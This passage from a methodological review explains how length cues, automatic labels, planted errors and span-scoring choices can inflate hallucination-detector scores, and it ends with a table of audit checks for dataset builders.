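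The models made these errors on their own, so the difference in length didn't come from planting errors in the data. Models may write more when they are wrong. The labelling could also contribute, because refusals counted as hallucinations, and a polite refusal is longer than a one-word answer. The paper reports the same pattern in HaluEval, even though HaluEval's prompt for question-answering errors limited how much longer a false answer could be.

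Automatic labelling can strengthen the link between an answer's length and its label. Many earlier studies labelled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was too low. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently failed this test, even when they were correct. On Mistral's answers to one dataset, the detection method eRank scored 0.925 with ROUGE labels but 0.678 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. A detector tested on ROUGE labels could get much of its score by recognising long answers.

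### Whether detectors use the clues

A detector that can see the source might ignore the clues that a source-free classifier has to use. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited the context until the correct label changed, to test whether models relied on such clues. In one case, the hypothesis is about a girl riding an ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, and the edited one puts her in the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still answer "contradiction" after the edit.

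They edited 600 examples that were likely to contain clues, because a source-free or simple word-based classifier had labelled them correctly. On the half from the standard inference dataset, a model trained on the full examples was right about 73% of the time, against 91% on ordinary test examples. The model clearly used the premise. Its lower score suggests that it may also have used the clues, although the edited examples could be harder for other reasons. Accuracy was only 42% on examples edited from "neither" to "supported". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, and found that whether models rely on such clues depends on the task and the dataset.

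Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, asked the same question about a large synthetic training corpus. The corpus contains multiple-choice reasoning problems in which the correct option comes from a real document and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model trained on it could learn to pick the human-written option without solving the problem.

The first stage of the audit tested whether a classifier could distinguish the options using only five statistics about each, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length, without seeing the text. Over 315,499 options, its AUROC was 0.562, slightly better than guessing.

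The second stage tested whether a model would exploit the difference:

1. A language model reworded every option, right or wrong, so that all of them had the same author. For code, it changed only names and formatting, because a full rewrite might have repaired the bug that made an option wrong.
2. One copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the original problems, and another copy trained on the same number of reworded ones.
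3. Both took a test with every option reworded, and then the same test with one wrong option restored to its original wording.

The measure of exploitation is the gap between the two tests:

gap = accuracy with all options reworded − accuracy with one wrong option restored

If training on the original data had taught the first copy to use the clue, its gap should have been larger than that of the copy trained on reworded problems. It was smaller, at 2.1 percentage points compared with 2.7. Xin concludes that an artefact can be detectable without the model using it.

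That conclusion is reasonable in principle, but this experiment supports it only weakly. Each copy was trained once, for only 60 steps. The two copies scored 28% and 30% on the unaltered four-option test, where guessing would score 25%. Models that had learned so little may not have had time to learn a shortcut either. The clue was also faint, far weaker than those RoBERTa detected in FactCC. Finally, the restored option was originally machine-written, so a model that had learned to prefer human writing would have no obvious reason to choose it.

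The AUROC for code was 0.416, which is worse than guessing and points to another problem with audits. Xin attributes the score to the wrong options differing from the right one by a single symbol, which leaves the classifier almost nothing to learn. That would explain a score of 0.5, but not one clearly below it. One possible cause is that near-identical options from the same problem ended up in both the training and the test data. A classifier that remembered the wrong options would then mistake the right one for another of them.

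### One marked span, many scores

The scores of detectors that mark spans also depend on how annotators drew the boundaries. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same detector output receives scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, entities or sentences, and on the metric used with each.

Suppose an annotator marks "throughout the year" in the museum answer and a detector marks only "year". Common metrics would score this result very differently:

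| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 21% |
| F1 over characters | 35% |
| Containment: the detector's span lies inside the annotator's | 100% |

Belikova and Rykov compared 6,280 pairs of differing annotations from the English part of Mu-SHROOM, where several people marked each answer. In 22% of the pairs, one person's spans lay inside the other's. They propose the containment metric for such cases but warn against using it alone, because marking a single character in each error would earn a perfect score while covering only 3.1% of the hallucinated text.

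### Checks for builders

Most of these audits take little work compared with collecting natural errors. The first five need only the data, except for one that also needs a small classifier. The rest require a trained detector.

| Check | Warning sign | Supporting study |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the commonest words, the endings and the lengths of answers under each label | One phrase or range of lengths predicts the label | Ivanov and colleagues; Proebsting and Poliak |
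| Train a source-free classifier at least as strong as the detector | Its accuracy is well above the share of the commoner label | Utama and colleagues |
| Read about 200 planted errors alongside their sources | Many of them are faithful | Utama and colleagues |
| Trace each example to its original document | Versions of one example are in both the training and test sets | Ivanov and colleagues |
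| Choose the span unit and metrics before testing | The ranking of detectors changes with the metric | Belikova and Rykov |
| Sort test answers by how much they copy from the source | The detector passes nearly everything that is copied | Utama and colleagues |
| Edit the source so that the correct label changes | The detector's verdict stays the same | Srikanth and Rudinger |
| Train a second detector on reworded data | Only the first detector loses accuracy when the clue is gone | Xin |
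| Rank natural errors by length alone | The detector does no better | *The Illusion of Progress* |

In a closed loop, the patterns in the generator's output change as it trains, so a builder has to repeat the source-free audit after every round. Kirchner and colleagues similarly tracked differences in style throughout their prover-verifier game.
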